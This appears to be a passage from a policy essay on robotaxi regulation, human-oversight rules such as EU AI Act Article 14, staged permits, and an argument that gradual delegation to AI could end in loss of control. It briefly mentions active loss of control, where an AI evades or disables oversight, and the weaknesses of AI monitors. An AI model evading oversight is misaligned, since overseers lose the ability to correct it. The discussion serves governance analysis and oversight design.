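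- The ordinance ignored kerb management, emergency response, traffic enforcement, insurance, privacy and data reporting.

Minneapolis Mayor Jacob Frey agreed that cities should have a role in regulating robotaxis, but he wanted the state to lead. His spokesperson warned that the proposed city ordinance would be "bait" for the state to override Minneapolis, according to MPR News' *Waymo robotaxi regulation up for Minneapolis City Council vote* (2026). It was unclear whether the city had the legal authority to impose the ordinance.

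The council tried to override the veto on 15 October but got only seven of the nine votes it needed, with five against, CBS News reported in *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance*. Wonsley said she would bring forward another proposal to protect drivers' jobs. Neighbouring St. Paul had ordered a study the day before, covering public transport, drivers, disabled people and emergency response, and had postponed any decision on rules.

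Waymo and Frey were probably right that a monitor in every car would remove most of the commercial reason to run robotaxis, since the main saving is the driver's wage. But the veto left drivers with no protection, and their jobs were not among the issues Frey wanted the city to address instead. A fee on robotaxi rides could pay for retraining or for reserve drivers without putting someone in every car, if the city had the power to charge it.

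### Britain and China give cities a larger part

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives some local authorities the veto that San Francisco lacks. A company offering a taxi-like service under the Act's passenger permits needs the consent of the local taxi licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London. China combines national pilot programmes with city rules, and a company often needs the city government's approval to remove the safety operator from the car.

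| Question | California | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves an expansion? | The DMV and the CPUC | The national government, with local consent for taxi-like services | National ministries for pilot vehicles, and city authorities for local operation |
| What evidence do they require? | Test miles and a safety case | Evidence that the vehicle can drive itself safely and legally | Staged tests on roads that the authorities choose |
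| Who must be able to intervene? | A remote operator, at emergency officials' direction | A licensed operator that handles problems when nobody on board is in charge | A safety officer on board, or a remote one if the city agrees |
| Who can withdraw permission? | The DMV and the CPUC | The national government | National and local authorities |

Under the British Act, ministers must set safety principles with the aim that self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, or that they make the roads safer overall. The first standard is higher than that of the average driver. Both a company and the manager responsible can commit a crime by withholding safety information or giving false information. The Cruise case shows why this offence matters. Most of these provisions remain untested because the government planned to bring the whole Act into force only in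 the second half of 2027.

China's Ministry of Transport issued trial guidelines in 2023 that require at least one remote safety officer for every three fully driverless taxis. The guidelines are probably the source of the ratio cited by Human Progress, which says regulators have since loosened it. A fixed ratio is easy to check, since an inspector only has to count staff and cars. But it doesn't account for how often the cars need help, so it can require too many people for a reliable system and too few for an unreliable one.

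### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union has gone furthest in writing human oversight into general law. Article 14 of its AI Act (2024) requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, the person in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it
- stay aware of the tendency to trust its output too much
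- interpret that output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse it
- stop the system safely.

Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

The Act's high-risk list includes AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. Software that keeps a light red while someone is still crossing would probably qualify, but software that only shortens queues might not, partly because an explanatory passage of the Act describes safety components of infrastructure as parts that protect it but aren't needed to run it. A city could therefore delegate all its signal timing and still dispute whether Article 14 applies.

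The Act mostly leaves vehicles to the EU's separate vehicle-approval rules, so Article 14 doesn't apply directly to a robotaxi. However, the European Commission must take Article 14's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules on AI safety components.

An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Duties for listed uses such as traffic and utilities now start on 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products start on 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027.

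### Ben Green's criticism

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, thinks that rules like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies, mainly for software that helps officials make decisions about people. His argument has three steps:

1. Policymakers allow a risky system on condition that a person oversees it.
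2. Research suggests that people are bad at this job. They defer to wrong advice, override good advice and often can't tell the two apart.
3. The requirement therefore makes the system look acceptable without making it safe, and when something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame the overseer.

Green wants an agency to justify using a system at all, and to show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, before the system starts operating. He says the public or its representatives should then approve or reject the plan. He doesn't conclude that governments should remove people from decisions.

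His criticism applies to part of the Minneapolis ordinance. A monitor who spends eight hours watching a car that rarely errs will probably lose attention, as the safety driver did in Tempe. If she missed a mistake, the company could blame her because she was licensed and within reach of the wheel. The ordinance's supporters didn't produce evidence that monitors would prevent crashes, and one opponent, Elizabeth Shaffer, complained that the council had not waited for a full research report.

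Green's objection defeats the claim that the monitor would catch split-second errors, but she could still prevent long blockages. When a Waymo stopped at a dark junction in December 2025, a person in the driver's seat could have driven it away within seconds. She would have had time to understand the situation and the controls to change it. Monitors in hundreds of cars could have moved them without joining a queue.

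The charge of legitimising robotaxis also doesn't fit this ordinance well, because the ordinance would probably have kept them out of the city. Its main aim was to keep drivers employed, and employing them as monitors does that even if they never touch the wheel.

Article 14 looks better than many of the policies Green criticised, since it names the tendency to trust machines and requires oversight to be effective. Its weakness is that it mostly describes what a person must be *able* to do. The signal engineer who receives 120 changes an hour and has time to check 60 may understand the software, know its limits and have a working override. She could appear to have every ability the article lists while half the changes go through unexamined.

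A strict regulator could reject oversight of half the cases as ineffective. Article 14 allows that reading but sets no numerical threshold that would require it. Green's remedy would fill the gap by requiring the city to show, before the system starts, what proportion of planted errors real staff catch when working at a realistic pace.

### Staged permits

SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, has proposed letting autonomous vehicle fleets grow only as evidence accumulates. Its 2025 framework starts with safety drivers, then moves to a driverless pilot and three commercial stages. The fleet limits depend on population, and the table shows them for San Francisco's roughly 830,000 residents.

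| Stage | Most cars per company in San Francisco | Hours and area | Blocked first responders allowed, per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | 330 | Any time, nearly anywhere | 0 |
| Driverless pilot | 170 | Evenings, mainly low-density areas | 7,000 |
| Commercial 1 | 330 | Evenings, mainly low-density areas | 3,000 |
| Commercial 2 | 1,700 | Midday and evenings, outside the urban core | 400 |
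| Commercial 3 | 3,300 | Any time, nearly anywhere | 200 |

To advance, a company must also drive a minimum distance and stay below limits on crashes, injuries, long stops and cars that staff have to retrieve. A company that exceeds a limit can be put on provisional status, returned to an earlier stage or stripped of its permit. Waymo has more than 1,200 cars in the city and runs them downtown at all hours, so it would need to be in the last stage.

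The limits on stops are the framework's best feature, because crash rates don't include stops. In the last stage, a company may have up to 200 retrievals per 100 million miles. By SFCTA's count, the December blackout led to at least 63 retrievals, which would use up the allowance for 31.5 million miles in one day.

An average can still hide such a day, because a company that drove 40 million miles in the review period could have all 63 retrievals in one evening and pass. The permit should therefore also limit how many cars may block traffic lanes at once.

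The injury limits are weaker evidence. SFCTA uses the national rate of 75 people injured per 100 million miles as a placeholder. A company may leave the first commercial stage after 2 million driverless miles, in which it would be expected to injure 1.5 people at the national rate. If each crash injured one person, a company twice as dangerous would still have about one chance in five of causing no more than one injury and passing. SFCTA itself describes the framework as a way to limit the public's exposure to risk, not to prove safety.

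The choice of benchmark matters as much as the distance. Waymo's own figure of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, or 67 per 100 million, is only just under the limit of 75, even though it's 82% below the human rate on the same streets. National figures include long stretches of quiet road and leave out unreported injuries. One crash can also injure several people, so Waymo might exceed the limit. SFCTA accepts that a real scheme would need local rates.

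### Tying the fleet to the people who supervise it

SFCTA's limits are based on counts of past problems, so a regulator using them can detect overloaded remote staff only afterwards. A permit could also set a minimum oversight capacity. The regulator would measure how long remote assistants take to answer requests, estimate how many requests each car sends in a bad hour, and set the fleet size so that assistants have time to spare.

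Suppose, as in the earlier queueing example, that 70 assistants need one minute per request, and that the permit allows them to be busy at most 80% of the time. They can then handle 70 × 60 × 0.8 = 3,360 requests an hour. That is enough for 3,360 cars on an ordinary day, when each car makes one request an hour, but only 1,120 in a blackout, when each makes three. If the permit based its limit on blackouts, the company would need 188 assistants to run 3,000 cars, or software that needs help less often.

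Companies would object to paying for more than 100 people who usually have little to do. A regulator could let them meet the test in other ways, such as automatically taking cars off the road as the queue grows. The greater danger is that a company could pass the test by removing useful checks, so it should have to show what a check has been catching before removing it.

Jeffrey Tumlin, then San Francisco's transport director, already raised this principle with California's DMV in 2024, suggesting that a fleet of 1,000 vehicles should face more rigorous disaster planning than a fleet of 10 (Tumlin, 2024).

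### Incident data for cities

These conditions fail if the regulator sees only what companies choose to publish. California has required robotaxi companies to report stoppages to the CPUC since 2025, but SFCTA found the first reports heavily redacted. The CPUC's website had listed some confidentiality claims as "under review" for more than three years. Companies' reports to regulators didn't include obstructions of first responders, one of SFCTA's main measures.

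Companies have a fair claim to protect passengers' privacy and some commercial details. SFCTA's model reports protect privacy by leaving out personal information. A city needs to know when and where a car stopped, how long it blocked the lane and who moved it, but not who was inside. Live data would help more in an emergency, because a dispatcher could send an ambulance down another street.

Cities should keep records of their own as well, since San Francisco's logs of the blackout included cases that Waymo didn't know about.

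### Automatic limits after failures

SFCTA would leave penalties to the regulator's judgment and require officials to justify and document each decision, because the same collision rate can describe very different events. In its simulation, a company called Omicron has one minor collision in the first 309,000 miles of its driverless pilot. That gives a rate of 324 collisions per 100 million miles, more than twice the limit of 132. An automatic suspension would punish Omicron for what might be bad luck. Provisional status lets it keep driving, and its rate falls as the miles accumulate.

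Officials who must decide whether to stop a service may hesitate when thousands of people use it. Inaction is safer if a limit takes effect automatically unless the official publicly lifts it. Such a limit would suit repeated failures of the same kind. For example, a permit might bar a company from freeways after its second entry into an active work zone within six months, and restore access only after a test that the regulator observes. Under that rule, Waymo would have lost freeway access on 5 November 2026, six days before the DMV acted.

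Automatic penalties also give companies a reason to hide failures, so they should depend on events that police, road crews or dispatchers can record independently. The first penalties should be small, such as barring the cars from one type of road or one district, or freezing the addition of new cars. Returning Waymo from SFCTA's last stage to its first commercial stage would cut its San Francisco fleet from more than 1,200 cars to about 330 and confine the remaining cars mainly to quiet districts in the evening. A regulator would hesitate to do that unless the city had another way to carry the passengers.

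## The argument that small handovers lead to near-total delegation

Imagine a city council that votes twelve times over ten years, each time handing one function to an autonomous system for a good reason. The council never votes on whether to hand over all twelve. For simplicity, it has powers over taxis and electricity that many real councils lack.

Its nine members form three groups of three. One group worries most about emergencies, one about jobs and one about fair treatment.

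| Vote | Function handed over | Reason | Group voting against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Traffic signals | Shorter queues | Emergencies |
| 2 | Street cleaning | Lower costs | Jobs |
| 3 | Parking fines | Fewer missed offences | Fairness |
| 4 | Taxis | Fewer injuries | Jobs |
| 5 | Water supply | Fewer leaks | Emergencies |
| 6 | Building permits | Answers in minutes instead of weeks | Fairness |
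| 7 | Buses | More night services | Jobs |
| 8 | Rubbish collection | Shorter routes | Jobs |
| 9 | Electricity distribution | Faster recovery from faults | Emergencies |
| 10 | Housing aid | Less paperwork | Fairness |
| 11 | Ambulance dispatch | Quicker arrivals | Emergencies |
| 12 | Checking the other eleven systems | Human auditors can't keep up | Fairness |

Every vote passes 6–3, and each member opposes four of the twelve handovers. Suppose each member dislikes those four enough to reject all twelve as a package. A single vote on the package would then fail 9–0. By voting on the handovers separately, the council has reached a result that all its members oppose, although each handover had a two-thirds majority.

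### The argument in five premises

1. Each handover looks beneficial by itself.
2. Each handover makes the next one cheaper and reversal dearer.
3. Oversight capacity grows more slowly than the number of decisions it has to cover.
4. Institutions respond to people partly because they rely on human workers and officials.
5. The institutions that could correct the drift come to depend on the same systems.

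Therefore, without deliberate limits, a city may reach near-total delegation that nobody chose.

Premises 1 to 3 explain why delegation keeps growing while people check less of the delegated work. They are not enough to establish that a city would reach near-total delegation, because officials could notice the trend and stop it. Premises 4 and 5 give reasons to think they might not. The conclusion is only that a city *may* reach that point, and the argument does not cover a city that sets limits and keeps to them.

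### Explicit and implicit alignment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about whole societies, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them in one role after another. This could happen if companies, governments and individuals simply kept choosing whatever worked best for them at the time, even if no AI system plotted a takeover.

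Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" to mean how far a system gives people what they want, and they distinguish two sources of it. Explicit alignment comes from people deliberately steering a system, such as by voting, striking or boycotting a company. Implicit alignment comes from the system's need for human work and thought. A shopper can reliably buy coffee, even if nobody who supplies it cares about her, because farmers, shippers and baristas earn a living by supplying it. She can pay for it mainly because she has a job too.

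A city's bus service has both explicit and implicit alignment. The explicit kind comes from residents' power to vote out a councillor who cuts their route. The implicit kind comes from the council's need for several hundred drivers, who live in the city, hear passengers complain and can refuse to work a dangerous schedule. Residents never voted for that protection, and they might not notice it until self-driving buses replaced the drivers. Kulveit and colleagues think people underrate implicit alignment because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

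Their account mainly supports premises 4 and 5. It also gives reasons to believe premises 2 and 3, since they expect people to stop training for jobs that machines may take, and AI to work too fast and on too large a scale for people to oversee. But the paper is theoretical and is about economies and states. It draws on history and economics and does not test whether any city or country is moving in this direction.

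### Passive loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, distinguishes active from passive loss of control. In the active kind, an AI system evades or disables human oversight. In the passive kind, which the twelve votes illustrate, people come to rely on AI so heavily for decisions or important services that their control weakens.

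*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) summarises the previous year's edition, which gave a fuller account of how this could happen. In that account, competition and trust lead people to delegate important decisions, which then become too complex or opaque for people to oversee effectively.

This shows that experts take the scenario seriously, but it doesn't show how likely the scenario is. The 2026 edition's section on loss of control sets passive loss of control aside in a footnote. The edition's evidence on human autonomy is mostly about individuals, such as doctors who lose skills or people who become attached to chatbots.

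The 2026 edition lists three features of a deployment that affect the danger: how critical the service is, what the AI system can reach, and what it has permission to do. A council can decide each one separately in every vote. For example, it could let software change how long traffic lights stay green without connecting it to the electricity grid.

### Accumulated damage and a sudden trigger

In Kulveit and colleagues' account, a society could keep running smoothly while its people lost influence. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, instead describes an "accumulative" catastrophe, in which many smaller harms gradually weaken society until some event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She contrasts this with a "decisive" catastrophe, which a superintelligent system causes abruptly.

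Her illustration, which she presents as a thought experiment rather than a forecast, is set in 2040. Cities are highly automated, criminals exploit insecure household devices, and fake media have destroyed public trust. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another.

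Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, offers the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 as a precedent. US share prices fell and rebounded in less than half an hour, briefly wiping out almost $1 trillion in value. The example supports the claim that slow delegation can end in sudden failure, since traders had automated their business over years and the crash took minutes. It doesn't show that the damage lasts, because prices began to recover after an automatic brake at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in a key futures contract for five seconds.

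Critics could say that a theory about so many interacting harms is too complex to be useful. Kasirzadeh replies that the complexity makes it more realistic. She wants bodies in each sector to monitor risks and share what they find. This only partly answers the objection, because almost any series of harms fits the theory until we see whether the collapse happens. A city could test a small part of the theory by recording every fault that spreads from one delegated system to another. If such faults became rarer as the city delegated more, its systems would not be weakening in the way she fears.

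### If every step is good, how can the total be bad?

The argument seems to fail at premise 1. If each handover leaves a city better off than it was before, the city must be better off after all twelve than it was at the start. Near-total delegation would then be beneficial, even though nobody planned it.

This is correct if councillors count every effect of each handover, but they may count only the effects on the function they are considering. Suppose each handover saves $10 million a year, but each *pair* of delegated systems adds an expected cost of $2 million, because one can disrupt the other or both rely on the same reserve staff. With *n* delegated functions, there are *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2 pairs.

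| Functions delegated | Savings | Pairs | Cost of the pairs | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $30 million | 3 | $6 million | $24 million |
| 6 | $60 million | 15 | $30 million | $30 million |
| 9 | $90 million | 36 | $72 million | $18 million |
| 12 | $120 million | 66 | $132 million | −$12 million |

The sixth handover adds nothing, and every later one makes the city poorer, although each proposal still promises to save $10 million.

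Connections between systems can also bring benefits. Signals that clear a path for an ambulance make automated dispatch more valuable, and if most pairs of systems worked like that, their combined effect would be better than expected from the separate proposals. So premise 1 is probably true as worded, but it leads to trouble only if the hidden drawbacks are larger than the hidden benefits. A council can guard against this by requiring each proposal to include an estimate of its effects on the functions already delegated.

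### Does going back always get harder?

The evidence for premise 2 is reasonable but incomplete. A camera bought for one function makes the next function cheaper to automate, and a taxi service is harder to restore once the drivers have left. Kulveit and colleagues add another mechanism, anticipatory disinvestment, which works before any handover. A student who expects software to take over signal timing within ten years may not study traffic engineering. The city could then run short of engineers before the software was good enough to replace them, and buy it anyway.

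Later handovers can also cost more than earlier ones. Cities tend to automate the easy tasks first, so the eleventh handover may need far more testing than the first. Reversing a handover can also become cheaper, for instance if suppliers adopt a common data format that lets a city switch between them.

Railway history supports both sides. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, uses track gauges as an example of how early choices become hard to undo. Britain settled its "gauge war" with an Act of Parliament in 1846. In the United States, one standard replaced more than twenty incompatible gauges after the Civil War. The winning gauge proved very durable, but railways built to other gauges had to convert, so people did reverse expensive choices once they had enough reason to coordinate.

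Premise 2 therefore describes a tendency that may hold for some functions and not others. A council could check whether it holds for a given function by estimating the cost of reversal before each vote and updating the estimate every year.

### Can software watch the software?

Automated monitoring is the best reason to doubt premise 3. For example, the signal engineer can check only 60 of 120 changes an hour. If 6 of the 120 are harmful and she picks 60 at random, she'll see about 3 of the harmful ones.

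If she had a program that flagged 90% of harmful changes and, by mistake, 10% of harmless ones, it would flag about 17 changes an hour (5.4 harmful and 11.4 harmless). She could examine them all in 17 minutes. If the city's signals made ten times as many changes, the program would flag 168 an hour, which three engineers could handle. Without the program, checking all 1,200 changes would take 20 engineers.

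She can also use her spare time to find out what the program misses. If she checks 20 randomly chosen unflagged changes an hour, she should find a harmful one about every nine hours, or roughly once a shift. If she started finding several a day, she would know that the program was failing.

Researchers are developing a similar approach for advanced AI, in which some AI systems oversee others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls it scalable oversight and lists it among methods still under development. It has two weaknesses that matter to a city:

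- The monitor may make the same mistakes as the system it checks. If both rely on one broken detector, both will treat a crowded road as empty.
- People may accept the monitor's judgment too readily. The same report describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI.

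Kulveit and colleagues warn that governments might need more AI to review an AI system's decisions. The council's twelfth vote creates this situation. Monitoring software can greatly extend human oversight if it uses separate sensors, comes from a different supplier and leaves people time for random checks. Otherwise, the council may wrongly believe that someone is effectively checking the system's decisions.

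### Lifts, metros and the workers who ran them

Cities have delegated two transport jobs almost completely without losing control of their government. Lift attendants once worked the doors and used a lever to try to stop level with each floor, but passengers now press a button. Lille opened a driverless metro line in 1983, and by the end of 2012 Paris had removed the drivers from Line 1, which had used them for more than a century.

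Public authorities still decide where the metro runs, what it costs and which safety rules apply. Control-room staff can halt the trains, and an inspector can close a lift. These cases show that delegating a task completely need not weaken democratic control. They also count against the idea that one handover automatically leads to others, because cities have run driverless trains for over forty years without handing over much else as a result.

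But lifts and metro trains follow fixed paths and each do one narrow job. They don't decide who receives housing aid or check other systems, so they are good precedents for street cleaning but poor ones for the council's last three votes.

The workers did lose influence. In September 1945, New York's lift operators and other building staff went on strike and kept many office workers from their desks. No one could do that today. In December 2019, French transport workers struck over pensions and shut most of the Paris metro, but the two driverless lines kept running. That probably pleased passengers on those lines, but it was also a small example of what Kulveit and colleagues describe: as a service needs people less, they lose a way to put pressure on those in charge. The loss was limited because strikers could still stop the other lines and residents could still vote.

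Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", whose governments live on oil or similar income, as an example of larger effects. These governments depend less on taxpayers and can use the money to keep powerful groups and the army loyal. Norway is a counterexample, since it has large oil revenues and a strong democracy, but its democratic institutions were well established before it found oil. Needing people's work and taxes therefore seems to be one of several things that keep governments responsive.

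A city that relied on fees from autonomous fleets could become a little like a rentier state. If those fees paid for 30% of its budget, officials who wanted to suspend a dangerous fleet would first have to find other money for parks and libraries. Even a fee meant to compensate taxi drivers could create this dependence.

Elections also can't replace everything that human staff do. A parking officer may let off a driver who is helping a disabled passenger. A housing officer may warn a councillor that a rule is denying aid to families who qualify, a problem voters might never have discovered. If software takes over both jobs, the city needs another way to find these cases, such as an appeals office whose staff can overrule the software.

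### Would people let it happen?

Premise 5 denies that institutions will correct one another, as when governments regulate companies, voters replace governments, and journalists expose failures in both. Kulveit and colleagues argue that an institution can also influence the ones meant to check it. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to shape public policy and public opinion.

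They also warn that a remedy can move the problem elsewhere. If AI takes people's jobs and the government supports them with money from AI companies, the payments relieve their poverty, but the government no longer needs taxes from their wages and now controls their income. In the twelve-vote city, the council might similarly respond to overworked auditors by buying auditing software from the company that runs the grid.

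Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that such scenarios leave out resistance. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh consider only feedback that makes matters worse, and neglect how people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. The Luddites broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička notes that many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled, which may help them organise.

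He also doubts that every country would follow the same path. The European Union has stronger employment protection than the United States, while the Chinese Communist Party has tighter control over how companies deploy AI. One region might slow down or reverse course while another continued.

The record in cities so far supports him. California suspended Cruise, and the Minneapolis council came within two votes of forcing through a rule that would have required a person in every robotaxi. Both cases are evidence against the idea that the public looks on passively.

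Jedlička's criticism needs some qualification. Kasirzadeh's scenario does include protests and riots, but they only speed up the collapse, which fits Jedlička's complaint. Kulveit and colleagues propose remedies such as compulsory human oversight and taxes on AI revenue, but they expect strong incentives to evade these measures and regard limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps.

Resistance doesn't always work, either. Jedlička accepts that the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived, that suppressing a revolt can strengthen the existing order, and that gradual disempowerment could continue for a long time before unrest interrupted it. His historical cases are analogies, and he doesn't estimate how often resistance succeeds.

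The disagreement depends largely on timing. Strikes and refusals are powerful while a service still needs the people taking part. When the council votes on taxis, bus drivers can stop the buses in support of the taxi drivers, but after the seventh vote there are no bus drivers left. Residents can still vote, sue and protest, but they have lost one of the quickest ways to make officials listen. Early resistance is therefore good evidence that a city can change course now, but weaker evidence that it could after ten more handovers.

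### From lost skills to a lost city

The premises can lead to modest or sweeping conclusions, and an argument that supports a modest conclusion may not be enough to support a sweeping one.

The smallest claim is that people lose the skill to run one service. This requires only that they stop practising and that nobody pays for a reserve of trained staff, as happened with lift attendants. A city can lose a skill even if premises 3 to 5 are false, and it can respond with drills and training without settling any larger question.

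It is a much bigger claim to say that people would lose control of a whole city. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and stresses that people can lose it at one level while keeping it at another. If a council's staff have forgotten how to time signals by hand, the council still has control at a higher level if it can decide that buses should go first and make sure that they do.

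Chin and colleagues also ask *who* has control. San Francisco can't withdraw a robotaxi permit, but California can. If residents lose control of their city's services, it may have passed to a company or a state government, with no machine in charge of anything. For the twelve votes to end in a loss of control over the city, at least three further premises must hold:

- The handovers include services that people can't do without, such as electricity and ambulances.
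- No outside body can restore control, whether a state or national government, a neighbouring city with spare staff or a rival supplier.
- Resistance fails or comes too late.

No city is known to be in this position, and one that was would not necessarily have lost control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts a scenario as loss of control only if regaining control would be "extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts that definition and treats the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible" as critical. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* uses a similar test, that there is "no clear path to regaining control". A city that needs 20 weeks to recruit taxi drivers would not meet that test, because it has a clear path to regaining control, even if the path is expensive.

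### From a city to humanity

The argument's most far-reaching conclusion is that humanity permanently loses its influence over its own future. Kulveit and colleagues think this could take two forms. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer and safer than ever, but AI systems make most of the important decisions and the economy increasingly serves ends other than human ones. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get land, energy and food because AI systems outcompete them. The twelve-vote city could resemble the relative form, with clean streets and quick permits but elections that change very little.

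To get from one city to all of humanity, the argument needs four more premises:

- AI can replace people in nearly all valuable work, including research, management and defence, and not only in running city services.
- This happens in nearly every country, so no society remains that could show an alternative or help the others.
- Votes, property rights and laws stop protecting people once governments no longer need their taxes, labour or military service.
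- No later generation can reverse the result.

Jedlička's point about differences between countries challenges the second of these. The evidence from cities can't establish any of them, because a city in trouble can get engineers and money from the rest of its country, whereas humanity would have no outside help.

As a rough calculation, suppose someone thinks each premise is 80% likely and independent of the others. The probability that the original five are all true is then 33% (0.8⁵). Adding the three about the city lowers it to 17% (0.8⁸), and adding the four about humanity as well lowers it to 7% (0.8¹²). The premises aren't really independent, because cheap and highly capable AI would make most of them more likely at once. The last figure could therefore be considerably higher, and even 7% would be alarming for an outcome that nobody could undo.

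Published estimates can be much higher. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 said he believed there was a 50% chance that humanity would gradually hand control of the Earth to artificial general intelligence and die out as a result. Anyone who shares this belief must give most of these premises a probability far above 80%, or think that a few of them make the rest almost certain.
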